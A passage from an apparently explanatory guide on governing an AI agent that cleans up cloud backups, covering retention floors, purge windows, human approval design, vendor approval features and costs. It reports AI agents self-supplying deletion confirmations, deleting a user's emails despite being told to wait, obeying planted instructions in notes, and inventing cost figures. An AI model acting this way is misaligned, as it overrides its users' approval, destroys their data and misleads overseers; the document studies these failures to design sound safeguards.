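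Lengthening the window to a year would help, but it would keep hundreds of daily copies to have a few old ones. Copies taken at longer intervals serve the same purpose for less money. If the owner archived one full copy every three months and kept each for a year, four copies would cost 4 × 2,000 GB × $0.0125 = $100 a month. After a fault lasting 60 days, the owner could return to a clean copy at most about five months old, but would have to rebuild the records entered since then. These copies belong on the recovery owner's list, because an agent that sorts snapshots by age will propose deleting them first.

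## Which changes need a person's approval, and does approval work?

A sign-off is a person's approval of one stated change, enforced by something other than the agent. The recovery owner can't review every deletion carefully before signing off. With 35-day retention, one snapshot of the example database expires each day, so a company with 50 such databases would send the owner 18,250 nearly identical requests a year.

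### Approving a rule instead of each deletion

Most of those requests follow from one decision about how long to keep daily copies of a database. Once the recovery owner has made it, they have nothing new to decide when asked to delete one more 35-day-old snapshot. It makes more sense for the owner to approve a rule once and let the execution identity, the separate login that performs deletions, delete whatever the rule covers.

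The rule needs more than an age limit. For the example database, it could cover only snapshots of that database made by the nightly schedule, once they are 35 days old and as long as 14 newer ones remain, and it could have an end date of 31 March 2027. Limiting the rule to nightly snapshots protects a snapshot that an engineer took by hand before a migration. Naming the database keeps the rule from applying to disks that somebody adds later. The end date makes someone reread the rule after staff and systems have changed.

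Rules also let the owner spend more time on unusual cases. Suppose agents make 200 proposals a week and the owner has time to study 20. Four of the 200 would remove a copy that somebody needs. If the owner picks 20 at random, they will study 0.4 of those four on average. If rules handle 180 and the remaining 20 include three of the four, the owner will study all three.

Having a person review only the unusual proposals works only if most of the mistakes are among them. Proposals to delete hand-made yearly copies or the last snapshot of an old server would be, because no sensible rule for nightly backups covers them. But if the auditors want one ordinary nightly copy and nobody has recorded that, the rule will delete it. The company can then recover the copy only during the purge window.

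### Who approves what

The table grades changes by how much they can destroy and what would limit the damage if the approval were a mistake.

| Change | Who approves it | What limits a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Lengthening a retention period, up to a set maximum | Nobody | No data is lost, though the bill rises |
| Deleting copies above the retention floor under an approved rule | Nobody, because the recovery owner approved the rule | The purge window |
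| A one-off deletion above the floor | The recovery owner | The purge window |
| Creating or widening a cleanup rule | The recovery owner | The floor and the purge window |
| Shortening a retention period or backing up less often | The recovery owner | The floor, and the purge window where the service has one |
| Excluding a system from backup | The recovery owner | Copies that already exist |
| Lowering the floor | Two people | The purge window |
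| Shortening the purge window or purging early | Two people | Nothing, for a copy above the floor |
| Turning off the approval requirement | Two people | The floor and the purge window, if nobody has changed them |

Retention increases need a maximum because backups can contain personal data and because of mistakes like the six-day backup that a customer accidentally kept forever in a locked vault. Below that maximum, an agent that keeps copies too long only wastes money.

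Excluding a system from backup deletes nothing immediately, so the company may not notice until it needs a recent copy. Removing a tag can have the same effect, so changes to tags that control backups need the same approval as changes to the backup schedule.

An agent can make a large cut in small steps, so the checking program should compare every proposed retention period with the one the owner last approved. If the owner last approved 35 days, the program should treat a cut from 20 days to 19 as a cut from 35 to 19.

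The last three changes in the table need two people because they weaken the protection against every other mistake. They are occasionally justified, for example when an engineer discovers that a snapshot contains personal data the company should never have collected, and the company wants to erase it before the window ends. Some services, such as AWS's Recycle Bin, don't allow early erasure.

### When to review deletions one by one

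Rules work when the copies are alike, but the copies a cleanup agent handles often aren't. A lifecycle rule can delete regular nightly snapshots without any AI. The agent is more useful for leftovers from retired scripts, deleted disks and half-finished migrations, each with its own history.

The old invoices in the earlier timeline show how a reasonable rule can fail. An owner might well approve a rule to delete snapshots 90 days after their disk is deleted, but hesitate over a request to delete "the only remaining copy of the old accounting server". The individual request would at least reach someone who might remember whether that copy is still needed.

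One-off deletions should therefore go to the recovery owner individually, as long as there are few enough to read. For a large backlog, the agent can group the snapshots by cause and ask about each group. Javed's leftover snapshots came from only two disks, so two decisions could have covered all 9,408.

Every snapshot in a group should come from the same disk and the same schedule or script, and the agent should explain how the group came to exist. An owner asked to approve the deletion of Javed's snapshots should first find out why two disks had so many. Any snapshot that doesn't fit the explanation should get its own request.

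### What NIST means by two people

Control CP-9(7) in NIST's security catalogue requires "dual authorization", also called two-person control, for deleting or destroying backups that an organisation has selected for this protection. Two qualified people must carry out the deletion or destruction, and they need enough expertise to judge whether it follows the organisation's policies.

An agent that proposes a deletion and a person who approves it don't meet this description, because it requires two people. A checking program doesn't count as the second person. Two people who approve a deletion without understanding what a retention period does wouldn't meet it either.

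NIST suggests rotating approval duty to make collusion harder. With a cleanup agent, rotation may also help because a new approver hasn't got used to the agent's requests. But the new approver may know less about the systems.

The control appears to be optional. Open Security Architecture, a site that reproduces NIST's list, marks the next control, on encrypting backups, as part of the standard sets for moderate-risk and high-risk systems, but doesn't mark CP-9(7) that way. An organisation that adopts CP-9(7) can choose which backups it covers. Read literally, the control would require two people for each routine expiry if it covered every backup. Applying it to everything below the floor or still in the purge window would match the last rows of the table.

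### What existing approval features cover

Azure, Veeam and AWS all sell backup features that require another person's approval, but the features protect different operations.

On Azure, a Resource Guard is a separate object that controls a list of critical operations on backup vaults. According to Microsoft's *About Multi-user authorization using Resource Guard*, someone other than the vault's administrator must own it. Azure refuses a protected operation unless the user also has permission on the Resource Guard. The guard's owner can grant that permission temporarily.

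The protected operations include editing a backup policy to reduce retention, moving a system to a policy with shorter retention and making backups less frequent. According to Microsoft's *Configure Multi-User Authorization and RBAC for backup*, these protections are on by default, but a customer can exclude them. An exclusion applies to every vault that uses the same guard. Customers can't exclude two operations, disabling soft delete and removing the guard's own protection.

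The approver grants a role, which can allow more than the one change they agreed to. Suppose the owner of the example database agrees to cut retention from 35 days to 14 and gives the cleanup agent the role for an hour. During that hour, Azure would also let the agent cut retention to 7 days or turn off soft delete, if its other permissions allow it. Giving the role to the execution identity for a few minutes is safer. The guard also covers only backups in vaults, so it doesn't stop anyone from deleting the original machine.

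*Four-Eyes Authorization*, from the backup software company Veeam, describes a feature of the same name that requires a second administrator to approve the deletion of a backup or snapshot. The person who made the request can reject it but can't approve it. By default, the software rejects the request if nobody responds within seven days, and the customer can set that limit anywhere from 1 to 30 days. Turning the feature off also requires a second person's approval.

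This feature restricts agents more than people. Once a customer turns it on, nobody can delete backups through PowerShell or the REST API, which scripts and agents commonly use. An agent that relies on them can still list backups to delete, but a person has to start the deletion in Veeam's console and a second person has to approve it. If the administrators are suitably skilled, this arrangement fits NIST's description well.

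Veeam's list of operations that need approval doesn't include retention changes. Its *Four-Eyes Authorization Request Expired* lists the operations that the software logs and doesn't name retention changes either, although that list ends with "other operations". A company should test whether approval is required by shortening the retention period on a backup it doesn't need. If the software accepts the change without a second person's approval, the company needs to control retention some other way.

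AWS Backup offers multi-party approval for logically air-gapped vaults, which are backup vaults with extra security. AWS (2025) introduced it so that customers could reach their backups after an intruder compromised their main account. According to *Multi-party approval for logically air-gapped vaults*, someone requests access from a recovery account and a team of trusted people votes. If enough approve, AWS creates an access point through which the recovery account can restore data. The team must have 3 to 20 members, and at least two must approve.

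The team's approval therefore controls who can access the backups, but not deletions or retention changes in an ordinary vault. A customer who sees "multi-party approval" in a feature list could easily assume it covers those too.

| Feature | Deleting backups | Shortening retention | What the approver agrees to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Resource Guard | Covers stopping a system's backups and deleting all its recovery points | Covered by default, but the customer can exclude it | A temporary role |
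| Veeam four-eyes authorization | Covers backups and snapshots | Not on the list | One listed operation |
| AWS Backup multi-party approval | Not covered | Not covered | Access to a vault from a recovery account |

A company on AWS can use the tags described earlier to build its own approval step for snapshot deletions. To require two people, it could use two tags, let each approver set only one, and allow the execution identity to delete only snapshots that have both.

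### What a request should show

Podala Narasimha recommends that an approval request show who asked, why, the action's exact details and a preview of its effect. For a retention change, the preview should come from the checking program's list of the backups that would be deleted, because an approver learns little from seeing "35" change to "14".

Suppose that on 7 October the agent asks to cut the example database's retention from 35 days to 14, on a service that applies the change to existing copies. There are no legal holds, and a recent copy has passed a restore test. The request could look like this:

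| Item | What the recovery owner sees |
|---|---|
| Change | Retention for the example database, from 35 days to 14 |
| Recovery points lost at once | 21, dated 3 to 23 September |
| Oldest daily copy left | 24 September; without the change, 3 September |
| Copy in the second account | One, dated 17 September, not affected |
| Legal holds | None; the program read the register at 09:10 today |
| Last restore test | The copy from 2 October passed on 4 October |
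| Slowest fault on record | Staff noticed it after 11 days |
| True saving | $42 a month |
| Last day to undo the change | 21 October |
| Approval expires | 8 October, 09:10 |

This information is enough for the owner to decide. The change would leave 13 days of history, and the slowest known fault took 11 days to notice, so saving $42 would leave a margin of only two days.

The program should fill in the facts in the approval request from the storage service, the register of holds and the record of restore tests. The agent's reasons can appear below, labeled as written by a language model. If the agent wrote the whole request, an error in its inventory would also appear in the evidence the owner uses to check the request.

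Some items in an approval request may be unknown. If the register of holds doesn't load, the request shouldn't go to the owner, who could read a blank line as "no holds".

### An approval should cover one change, once

An approval is useful only if the agent makes the change the person saw. Podala Narasimha ties each approval to a hash of the tool and its settings. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and almost any change to the data produces a different code. With this check, the agent couldn't use an approval for 14-day backup retention to set 7-day retention, or apply it to another database.

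For backups, the hash should also cover the list of copies the change would delete, because the same command can have different effects at different times, as with "destroy" at DataTalks.Club. He and Yu address a similar problem by tying permission to an expected version of the target and by distinguishing a resource from a later one created under the same name.

In the example, making the cut to 14 days one day late, on 8 October, would remove the 24 September snapshot, which the request said would stay. This is one reason the approval should expire after a day. If the list at execution time includes a copy that wasn't on the approved list, the execution identity should stop and ask for approval again.

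An approval should also work only once. Suppose the agent shortens the backup retention period as approved, and an hour later the owner regrets it and restores the 35-day period. If the connection failed during the first attempt, the agent might send its request again and undo the owner's correction. In He and Yu's design, a permission counts as used even if the response is lost, and the system has to find out what happened instead of repeating the action.

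The agent must not be able to supply the approval itself. Some tools require the calling program to set a "confirm" option before they delete anything, but an agent can set that option without asking anyone. In tests by Yao, Yang and colleagues (*When Neither Side Confirms*, 2026), one model that a user had asked to delete a note set the option on its first call in 135 of 160 runs, without checking with the user.

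A "yes" typed into a chat is also weak if only the agent checks for it. Summer Yue had told her agent to wait for her approval, and it deleted her emails anyway. The owner should approve through a separate login that the agent can't use. NIST describes a related identity check, in which a system contacts the user over a second channel, such as a mobile phone, to confirm that a request came from them.

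*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) found that the approval steps in several widely used agent frameworks were unreliable. The storage service itself should therefore refuse any request that lacks the required approval.

Approval rules enforced only in the backup software can leave a gap. In *Four-Eyes Authorization*, a thread on Veeam's user forum, a customer points out that someone could delete the backup files directly from the ordinary disk that stores them, without going through Veeam. Another user replies that the approval feature protects against actions inside Veeam and that the files need immutable storage, which blocks deletion for a set time. A retention floor has the same purpose.

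### Most agent tools don't ask

Yao and colleagues studied how often a person gets the chance to stop a destructive action when an agent works through the Model Context Protocol. Either the tool server or the host program, which is the application where the user runs the agent, could ask the person for approval. The protocol's specification recommends that a person be able to refuse but doesn't require either program to ask.

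For the tool servers, the researchers took 1,000 code repositories from the protocol's official registry, including the 200 most popular and 800 chosen at random from the rest. A simple program searched the code for tools that might be destructive, meaning they could irreversibly delete data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. Two language models from different developers then classified a sample of 366 tools, and a third settled disagreements. The models labeled 269 of the tools destructive.

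An estimated 90% of destructive tools have no confirmation step on the server, with a 95% confidence interval of 82% to 95%. The estimate includes a correction for tools that the search missed, based on a full examination of 40 of the repositories, where the search had missed 83% of the destructive tools. Two people checked 60 of the models' classifications and agreed with the type of confirmation in 58 of them.

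The researchers found 168 destructive tools whose servers, by default, ask the user for confirmation through the host program. If the host program can't display the question, 130 of these tools can still run, either with no confirmation or with one supplied by the model.

The host programs make more difference. The researchers traced the code of 41 popular open-source host programs and found that 32 had no approval step by default. These were 16 of the 25 finished applications and all 16 of the software kits for building agents. Seven of the 41, including the code editor VS Code, asked for approval before ordinary tool calls.

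The researchers then paired each of the 269 destructive tools with each of the 25 applications. In 60.7% of the pairs, the action would run with no enforced human approval. Adding seven closed-source applications, which the researchers assessed from their documentation, lowered the figure to 47.5%, so the result depends a good deal on which applications are included. Both figures describe default settings, which a company can change, and don't account for how many people use each combination.

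The researchers also tested planted instructions, which are a risk for a cleanup agent that reads tickets or snapshot descriptions. They added a line to some notes telling the agent to delete another note that the user hadn't mentioned. Of five low-cost models, one never followed the instruction, and the other four together deleted the note in 479 of 960 runs.

If every host program asked for approval before using any tool not marked read-only or non-destructive, the share of pairs without approval would fall from 60.7% to 5.4%. The remaining pairs involve destructive tools that their makers marked as safe. Users would also be interrupted much more often. The share of pairs in which they have to approve a harmless tool that the search program had flagged as destructive would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

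These approval prompts are poorly suited to backups because a cleanup agent may use the same tool to delete every snapshot. A host program that relies on the tool's label to decide when to ask for approval would then treat a worthless test copy the same as the last copy of some invoices.

### Do people read what they approve?

These figures don't measure how often people approve an agent's requests without reading them. Yao and colleagues checked whether a program waits for a person's decision, and they state that they didn't measure whether users read the prompts. Podala Narasimha lists approval fatigue, the tendency to stop paying attention after many requests, as a drawback of his design but gives no data on it.

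Fatigue could cancel the benefit of asking more often. With current defaults, the user is asked in about 35% of the pairs that involve a destructive tool. If every host program asked, the share would be about 94%. Suppose users now read 60% of prompts carefully, so they carefully consider about 21% of destructive actions (35% × 60%). If the extra prompts reduced careful reading to 22%, the result would again be about 21% (94% × 22%), and users would have more than twice as many interruptions from harmless tools. Both reading rates are assumptions, but they show how far careful reading could fall before the extra prompts stopped helping.

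A high approval rate doesn't show that people have stopped reading the requests. If 97 of 100 requests are sound, a careful owner approves 97, only three fewer than an owner who approves everything. The company can learn more by adding test requests that the owner ought to refuse, such as a retention cut whose summary shows a legal hold. The execution identity must refuse these requests even if the owner approves them.

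If the owner approves 6 of 20 test requests, the estimated failure rate is 30%, although with such a small sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 54%. That would still be a clear warning. Sending the owner fewer requests would probably help more than reminding them to be careful. The company can send fewer by moving routine deletions under approved rules.

How the software presents requests also affects how closely people read them. Veeam lets an administrator approve several at once, which is convenient for related deletions but makes it easy to approve an unusual one along with the rest. A company could allow this for requests that share a stated cause and require a separate decision for each retention change. The software could also require the owner to type the date of the oldest copy that will remain, which is harder to do without reading the request than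 clicking a button.

A request that nobody answers before it expires should be treated as refused, as it is in Veeam. If the owner still approves most of the test requests after these changes, the company should assume that sign-off catches very little and choose a floor and purge window that would be long enough without sign-off.

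## What do these controls cost in money, time and attention?

Longer floors and purge windows use storage, and sign-offs take staff time. Whether a company can afford them depends on how much its cleanup saves. Cutting one example database from 35 days of retention to 7 saves $56 a month, so making the same cut to 500 such databases would save $28,000 a month.

### The bill for 500 databases

The cut removes 14,000 snapshots and frees 560,000 GB. AWS keeps charging the standard rate for snapshots in the Recycle Bin, according to AWS's *How do I view and understand my Amazon EBS billing information?*, so a 14-day purge window delays the saving at a one-off cost:

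560,000 GB × $0.05 × 14/30 = about $13,000

This is 47% of one month's saving. The percentage depends only on the length of the window, because smaller databases or cheaper storage reduce the cost and the saving in the same proportion.

If routine expiries also pass through the bin, they add $28 a month per database, or $14,000 a month across the company. A company that already sent them through the bin was paying that before the cut, so it still saves the full $28,000. A company that turns the bin on for the first time saves only half of that.

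A 14-day retention floor gives up $14 a month per database in savings, or $7,000 in total.

Staff time can cost far more. Keeping 500 databases at seven copies each means deleting 3,500 snapshots a week. Reviewing each one for three minutes would take 175 hours a week. At $100 an hour, that comes to about $76,000 a month, nearly three times the saving. If approved rules cover most of the deletions and only 400 a week go to the recovery owner, the reviews take 20 hours a week and cost about $8,700 a month. If the owner reviews only changes to the rules, five a week at 15 minutes each, the cost is about $540 a month.

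| Control | Cost | Share of the $28,000 monthly saving |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day window for the snapshots removed by the cut | $13,000, once | 47% of one month |
| 14-day window for routine expiries, if new | $14,000 a month | 50% |
| 14-day floor | $7,000 a month | 25% |
| Reviewing 400 deletions a week | $8,700 a month | 31% |
| Reviewing 5 rule changes a week | $540 a month | Under 2% |

The 31% figure makes individual review look more affordable than it is. Nightly copies expire on day 35 anyway, so deleting one on day 7 saves about $1.87, while reviewing the deletion costs $5. The 400 reviewed deletions save about $3,200 a month and cost $8,700 to check. Individual review makes more sense for a leftover snapshot that no rule will delete. If the snapshot costs $2 a month to keep, deleting it covers the cost of the review in under three months.

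Reviews are worth their cost only if they prevent larger losses. With the earlier assumptions of a 2% yearly chance of needing an old copy and a $200,000 loss without one, the company would expect ten such losses a year across 500 databases. Those losses would total $2 million and the cut would save only $336,000, so the company shouldn't make the cut at all. The cut suits databases whose older copies matter less. If a missing copy costs $5,000, the expected losses are $50,000 a year. Reviewing 400 deletions a week costs $104,000 a year, more than twice the losses it could prevent. Reviewing the rule changes costs $6,500 a year and saves more than it costs if it prevents two of the ten losses.

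### Which assumptions matter

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Monthly saving | Cost of reviewing deletions | Cost of reviewing rule changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $28,000 | 31% of the saving | 2% |
| Each database changes by 10 GB a day, not 40 | $7,000 | 124% | 8% |
| Storage costs $0.095 per GB-month, not $0.05 | $53,200 | 16% | 1% |
| Reviews take longer: 10 minutes per deletion, an hour per rule change | $28,000 | 103% | 8% |

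The cost depends most on the number of decisions, then on the minutes each one takes. Three minutes is probably too little time to find out what an unfamiliar snapshot is for. Rule reviews stay cheap even with more rules. If every database had its own rule and the owner renewed each one yearly, the roughly ten renewals a week would cost about $1,000 a month.

The agent also costs money to run, and the amount is hard to predict. AWS's Jerry Rapisarda told SiliconANGLE that a single prompt to an agent could use 20,000 tokens or two million, depending on the system's design. Model providers charge by the token, a short piece of text. At an assumed $5 per million tokens, a prompt would cost 10 cents or $10, and 400 proposals a week, at one prompt each, would cost about $170 or $17,000 a month. Oliver (2026), in *Agentic FinOps*, an article for the FinOps Foundation, therefore recommends a spending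 cap and a limit on the number of steps an agent may take.

### A cleanup that isn't worth running

Suppose another company has 300 old snapshots, each the last copy of a different retired test server. Each holds 20 GB and costs $1 a month, so deleting them all would save $300 a month. Because no two have the same history, the recovery owner needs about 20 minutes to trace each one. Tracing them all takes 100 hours and costs $10,000, which the company would recover after 33 months of savings. If the owner ends up keeping a third of the snapshots, recovering the cost would take 50 months.

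The company shouldn't run this cleanup. It could have the agent archive the snapshots instead, which would cut the cost from $300 to $75 a month without anyone having to decide which ones matter. Javed's cleanup made more sense because the team had only two disks to trace.

Small savings like these are becoming a larger part of the work. In the FinOps Foundation's *State of FinOps 2026* survey (1,192 respondents), practitioners report that they have dealt with the "big rocks" of waste and now face many smaller savings that take more effort. One had reached 97% optimization in AWS's Cost Optimization Hub, which lists possible savings, and had deliberately left the other 3% for business reasons.

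Some deletions save nothing at first. AWS applies the 90-day minimum charge for archived snapshots even while they are in the Recycle Bin. If an agent deletes a snapshot archived last month, the bill won't fall for another two months. The checking program should reject such proposals before they reach a person.

### When the disk is full

AWS customers pay for a snapshot during its purge window, but it doesn't take up space on their own disks. A company that runs its own backup storage has a fixed amount of space, and locked or recently deleted backups keep occupying it.

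Administrators on Veeam's user forum describe what happens when immutable backup storage fills up. In *Deleting immutable backup repository content?*, Backup.Operator had 252 KB free out of 3.4 TB. Backups were failing, and the administrator asked how to remove the oldest ones. In *Deleting from a full Linux Immutable Repo*, the deletion itself failed because it needed free space to run. Remote login was off, and the administrator didn't want to travel an hour to the office "just for a simple clean up".

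Removing the protection may not free space either. In *Free space immutable repository*, Ramos Oviedo describes unlocking backups with an administrator's account and deleting them without recovering the space. A Veeam product manager replied that several backup files may share the same blocks, as snapshots do.

Keeping spare capacity is better than shortening the retention window. Dell's *PowerStore*, a support page about storage systems that have run out of space, recommends adding drives and lists deletion as an alternative. A system in write protection must recover at least 16 GB to leave it, so the administrator has to delete a volume with at least that much unique data. Dell also tells customers to pause snapshot schedules and any outside automation that manages volumes before they start freeing space. That should include a cleanup agent, which could otherwise delete snapshots while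 people are working out what is safe to remove.

A company can calculate how much room it needs. With 7-day retention and a 14-day window, the example database would need 2,240 GB for its live copies and 560 GB for the deleted ones. If total backup storage grows by 20 GB a day and new drives take 30 days to arrive, the company has to order them while at least 600 GB is still free. Reserving some space with a large dummy file also helps. In an emergency, an administrator can delete that file instead of a backup so that other commands have space to run.

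If the company still has to purge some data early, it can require a second person's approval. Pure Storage, which sells storage systems, requires a conference call between its support staff and two authorized contacts, each with a PIN, before anyone can permanently erase protected data early. Restoring data that is still waiting for erasure doesn't require the call. The call makes an early purge slow, but it also prevents an agent that has taken over one administrator's login from purging data alone.

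Purge windows also add smaller chores. Everpure's *FlashArray SafeMode with vVols* tells users of the same protection to plan for more objects on the system, because deleted ones stay until their timer ends. In *Pure Storage snapshot job completes with a warning*, another thread on Veeam's forum, a user with a seven-day delay reports that everything works but the backup job ends with a warning. If that happens every night, staff may learn to ignore warnings, including one about a failed backup. The company should filter out the harmless message by its exact text and leave the other alerts on.

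### Approvers in other time zones

If a team in San Francisco sends an approval request at 5 pm on a Friday, it reaches a recovery owner in London at 1 am on Saturday. If the owner reads it at 9 am on Monday, it has waited 56 hours, and a request with a 24-hour limit has already expired. The delay costs about $2,200 in lost savings for the cut to all 500 databases, or about $4 for a single database.

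If the request expires every weekend, the money matters less than the risk that the team will decide the approval process doesn't work and look for a way around it. A named deputy in the other time zone can prevent this, provided the deputy has the same authority, uses the same written criteria and isn't responsible for the storage bill. If a change needs two people, each needs a deputy. When a request expires, the checking program should send a new one with an updated list of snapshots.

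According to Google Cloud's *How Google protects its production services*, nobody can get access to Google's foundational services without another employee's approval, even in an emergency. Google has staff at work around the clock, so it can always find a second person. A company with two administrators often can't, so it should rely on spare capacity and longer windows to make urgent deletions rare.

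### Engineers who widen the agent's permissions

An engineer who has to answer 400 requests a week can stop them in a minute by giving the agent administrator permissions. This saves 20 hours a week, and nothing visibly goes wrong until the agent deletes something it shouldn't.

Barrett, Joyner and colleagues similarly warn in *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter of a book by Google engineers, that staff without an adequate place to run software tests will bypass the controls and run them on live systems. Google also describes engineers resisting a proxy, a program that checks their commands before passing them on, because they may want to connect to live systems directly.

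The company can require the same approval for changes to the agent's permissions as for retention changes. An account-wide policy can deny deletion to the agent's identity even if an engineer later grants that permission. A program can also compare the agent's permissions with the approved list each day and report any difference to the recovery owner.

The company should also find out why the engineer wanted the prompts to stop. If 300 of the 400 requests concern the same kind of nightly copy, the engineer has a fair complaint, and the company should add a rule for those copies. An engineer who can get such a rule approved within a day has much less reason to hand out administrator's rights.

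### Emergency access that becomes routine

Many companies keep an emergency route, called "breakglass", that bypasses their normal permissions. Barrett and colleagues warn that emergency access "can become an everyday occurrence" unless companies have a strong habit of reviewing it.

Hospitals provide some evidence that exceptions to access controls can produce more log entries than anyone reviews. Their record systems let staff open a patient's file without the usual permission if they need it for treatment. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) examined one hospital's access logs and concluded that staff used these exceptions too often for them to count as exceptions. The log was also too large to audit for misuse, and many of the recorded reasons were uninformative. *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (Hystad, 2014), a master's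 thesis based on a Norwegian hospital trust, still found extensive use of exceptions and long logs that nobody followed up systematically.

Emergency deletion of backups should be much rarer than emergency access to medical records. Hystad notes that health care allows access when in doubt, because a doctor without the right information can harm a patient. Most other safety-critical systems refuse when in doubt, and a company can do the same with backups, since keeping a snapshot for another week rarely hurts anyone.

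Only people should have emergency rights to delete backups. These rights should expire automatically, perhaps after an hour, and the recovery owner should get a message each time someone uses them. Barrett and colleagues describe reliability teams that could review the past week's emergency access at a regular meeting, where colleagues know the systems well enough to spot an odd request. They also treat repeated use for the same task as a sign that the normal tools lack something. A company needs more disk space if an administrator uses emergency rights every month to free it up.

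Each use should also record a ticket number. Google requires structured references like this because a program can check them more easily than free text. For a backup deletion, the program could check that the ticket exists, concerns the same disk and was open at the time.

Too many emergency prompts can cause the problem they are meant to prevent. The American Medical Association's *Are “Break-the-Glass” functions required for employee EHR access?* supports removing these prompts from the records of patients who are also employees, unless the employee has asked for the restriction. A company could similarly remove extra prompts for routine snapshots and keep them for the last copy of a backup and for retention changes.

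### What practitioners say about waiting for approval

Many people who manage cloud costs don't use an agent yet, so they haven't had to decide how many approvals one needs. Oliver attributes the slow adoption partly to practitioners having little authority to pass on to an agent. They described needing written policy and approval from business and security staff even to switch off development servers. Reliability is another reason. The most detailed agent that a FinOps community member had described made up costs despite explicit instructions never to invent figures.

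Some practitioners and vendors believe an agent isn't worth having if it needs approval for every step. CloudBolt, which sells software for managing cloud costs, argues in *The Kubernetes Automation Trust Gap No One Talks About* (2026), "If every action still needs approval, you have not really handed it over." It commissioned a survey of 321 people who run Kubernetes at companies with at least 1,000 employees. In the survey, 71% require a person's review before software changes how much processing power and memory a program gets, and 69% say making such changes by hand becomes impractical before they reach 250 a day. The 500 databases would need 500 deletions a day.

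According to the FinOps Foundation, organizations that spend over $100 million a year on the cloud average 8 to 10 FinOps practitioners, plus some contractors. Twenty hours of reviews a week would take up half of one person's time. Respondents also asked for tools with automated fixes and "easy buttons".

Companies are already slow to remove cloud waste. Harness' *$44.5 Billion in Infrastructure Cloud Waste Projected for 2025* (2025), based on a survey of 700 developers and engineering leaders in late 2024, reports that identifying and removing idle or unused resources took an average of 31 days. CloudBolt's *Why Most FinOps Teams Are Still Stuck* reports that 58% of organizations take weeks or longer even when the waste is clear. Both companies sell automation, so they benefit from making the delay look expensive. Still, a 31-day delay in cutting the 500 databases would cost about $29,000,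 more than twice as much as the 14-day purge window.

Other practitioners see the caution as justified. One respondent said they manage for "resilience during the worst five minutes of the quarter", not for average use. Yet 59% of respondents let software release new code to production automatically. CloudBolt's explanation is that new code feels like an addition, whereas cutting resources takes away a safety margin. Backups are a safety margin too, and mistakes with them are harder to correct, because a company can give a program its memory back within minutes but can't recover a purged snapshot.

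Waiting also costs little when a change is rare. Delaying the cut across all 500 databases costs about $930 a day, and a company would make a cut that size perhaps once a year. A week's delay would cost about $6,500, less than 2% of the yearly saving.

Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different decisions. Approving each nightly expiry costs $5 to save $1.87, so those who object to constant approval are right about routine deletions. The delay is tolerable for retention changes, where one mistake can affect hundreds of databases. Most respondents wanted a mix of human control and automation. Asked how the balance should shift, 37% chose automation within guardrails, 32% wanted people to decide with automation's help, and 17% wanted mostly autonomous operation.

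Oliver suggests adding authority one task at a time, after testing the agent on past cases where the team already knows the answer. For backups, a company could give the agent an old inventory from just before someone needed a restore and ask what it would delete. If the agent's list includes the copy the company later used, the recovery owner has a reason to keep requiring their approval for that kind of deletion.
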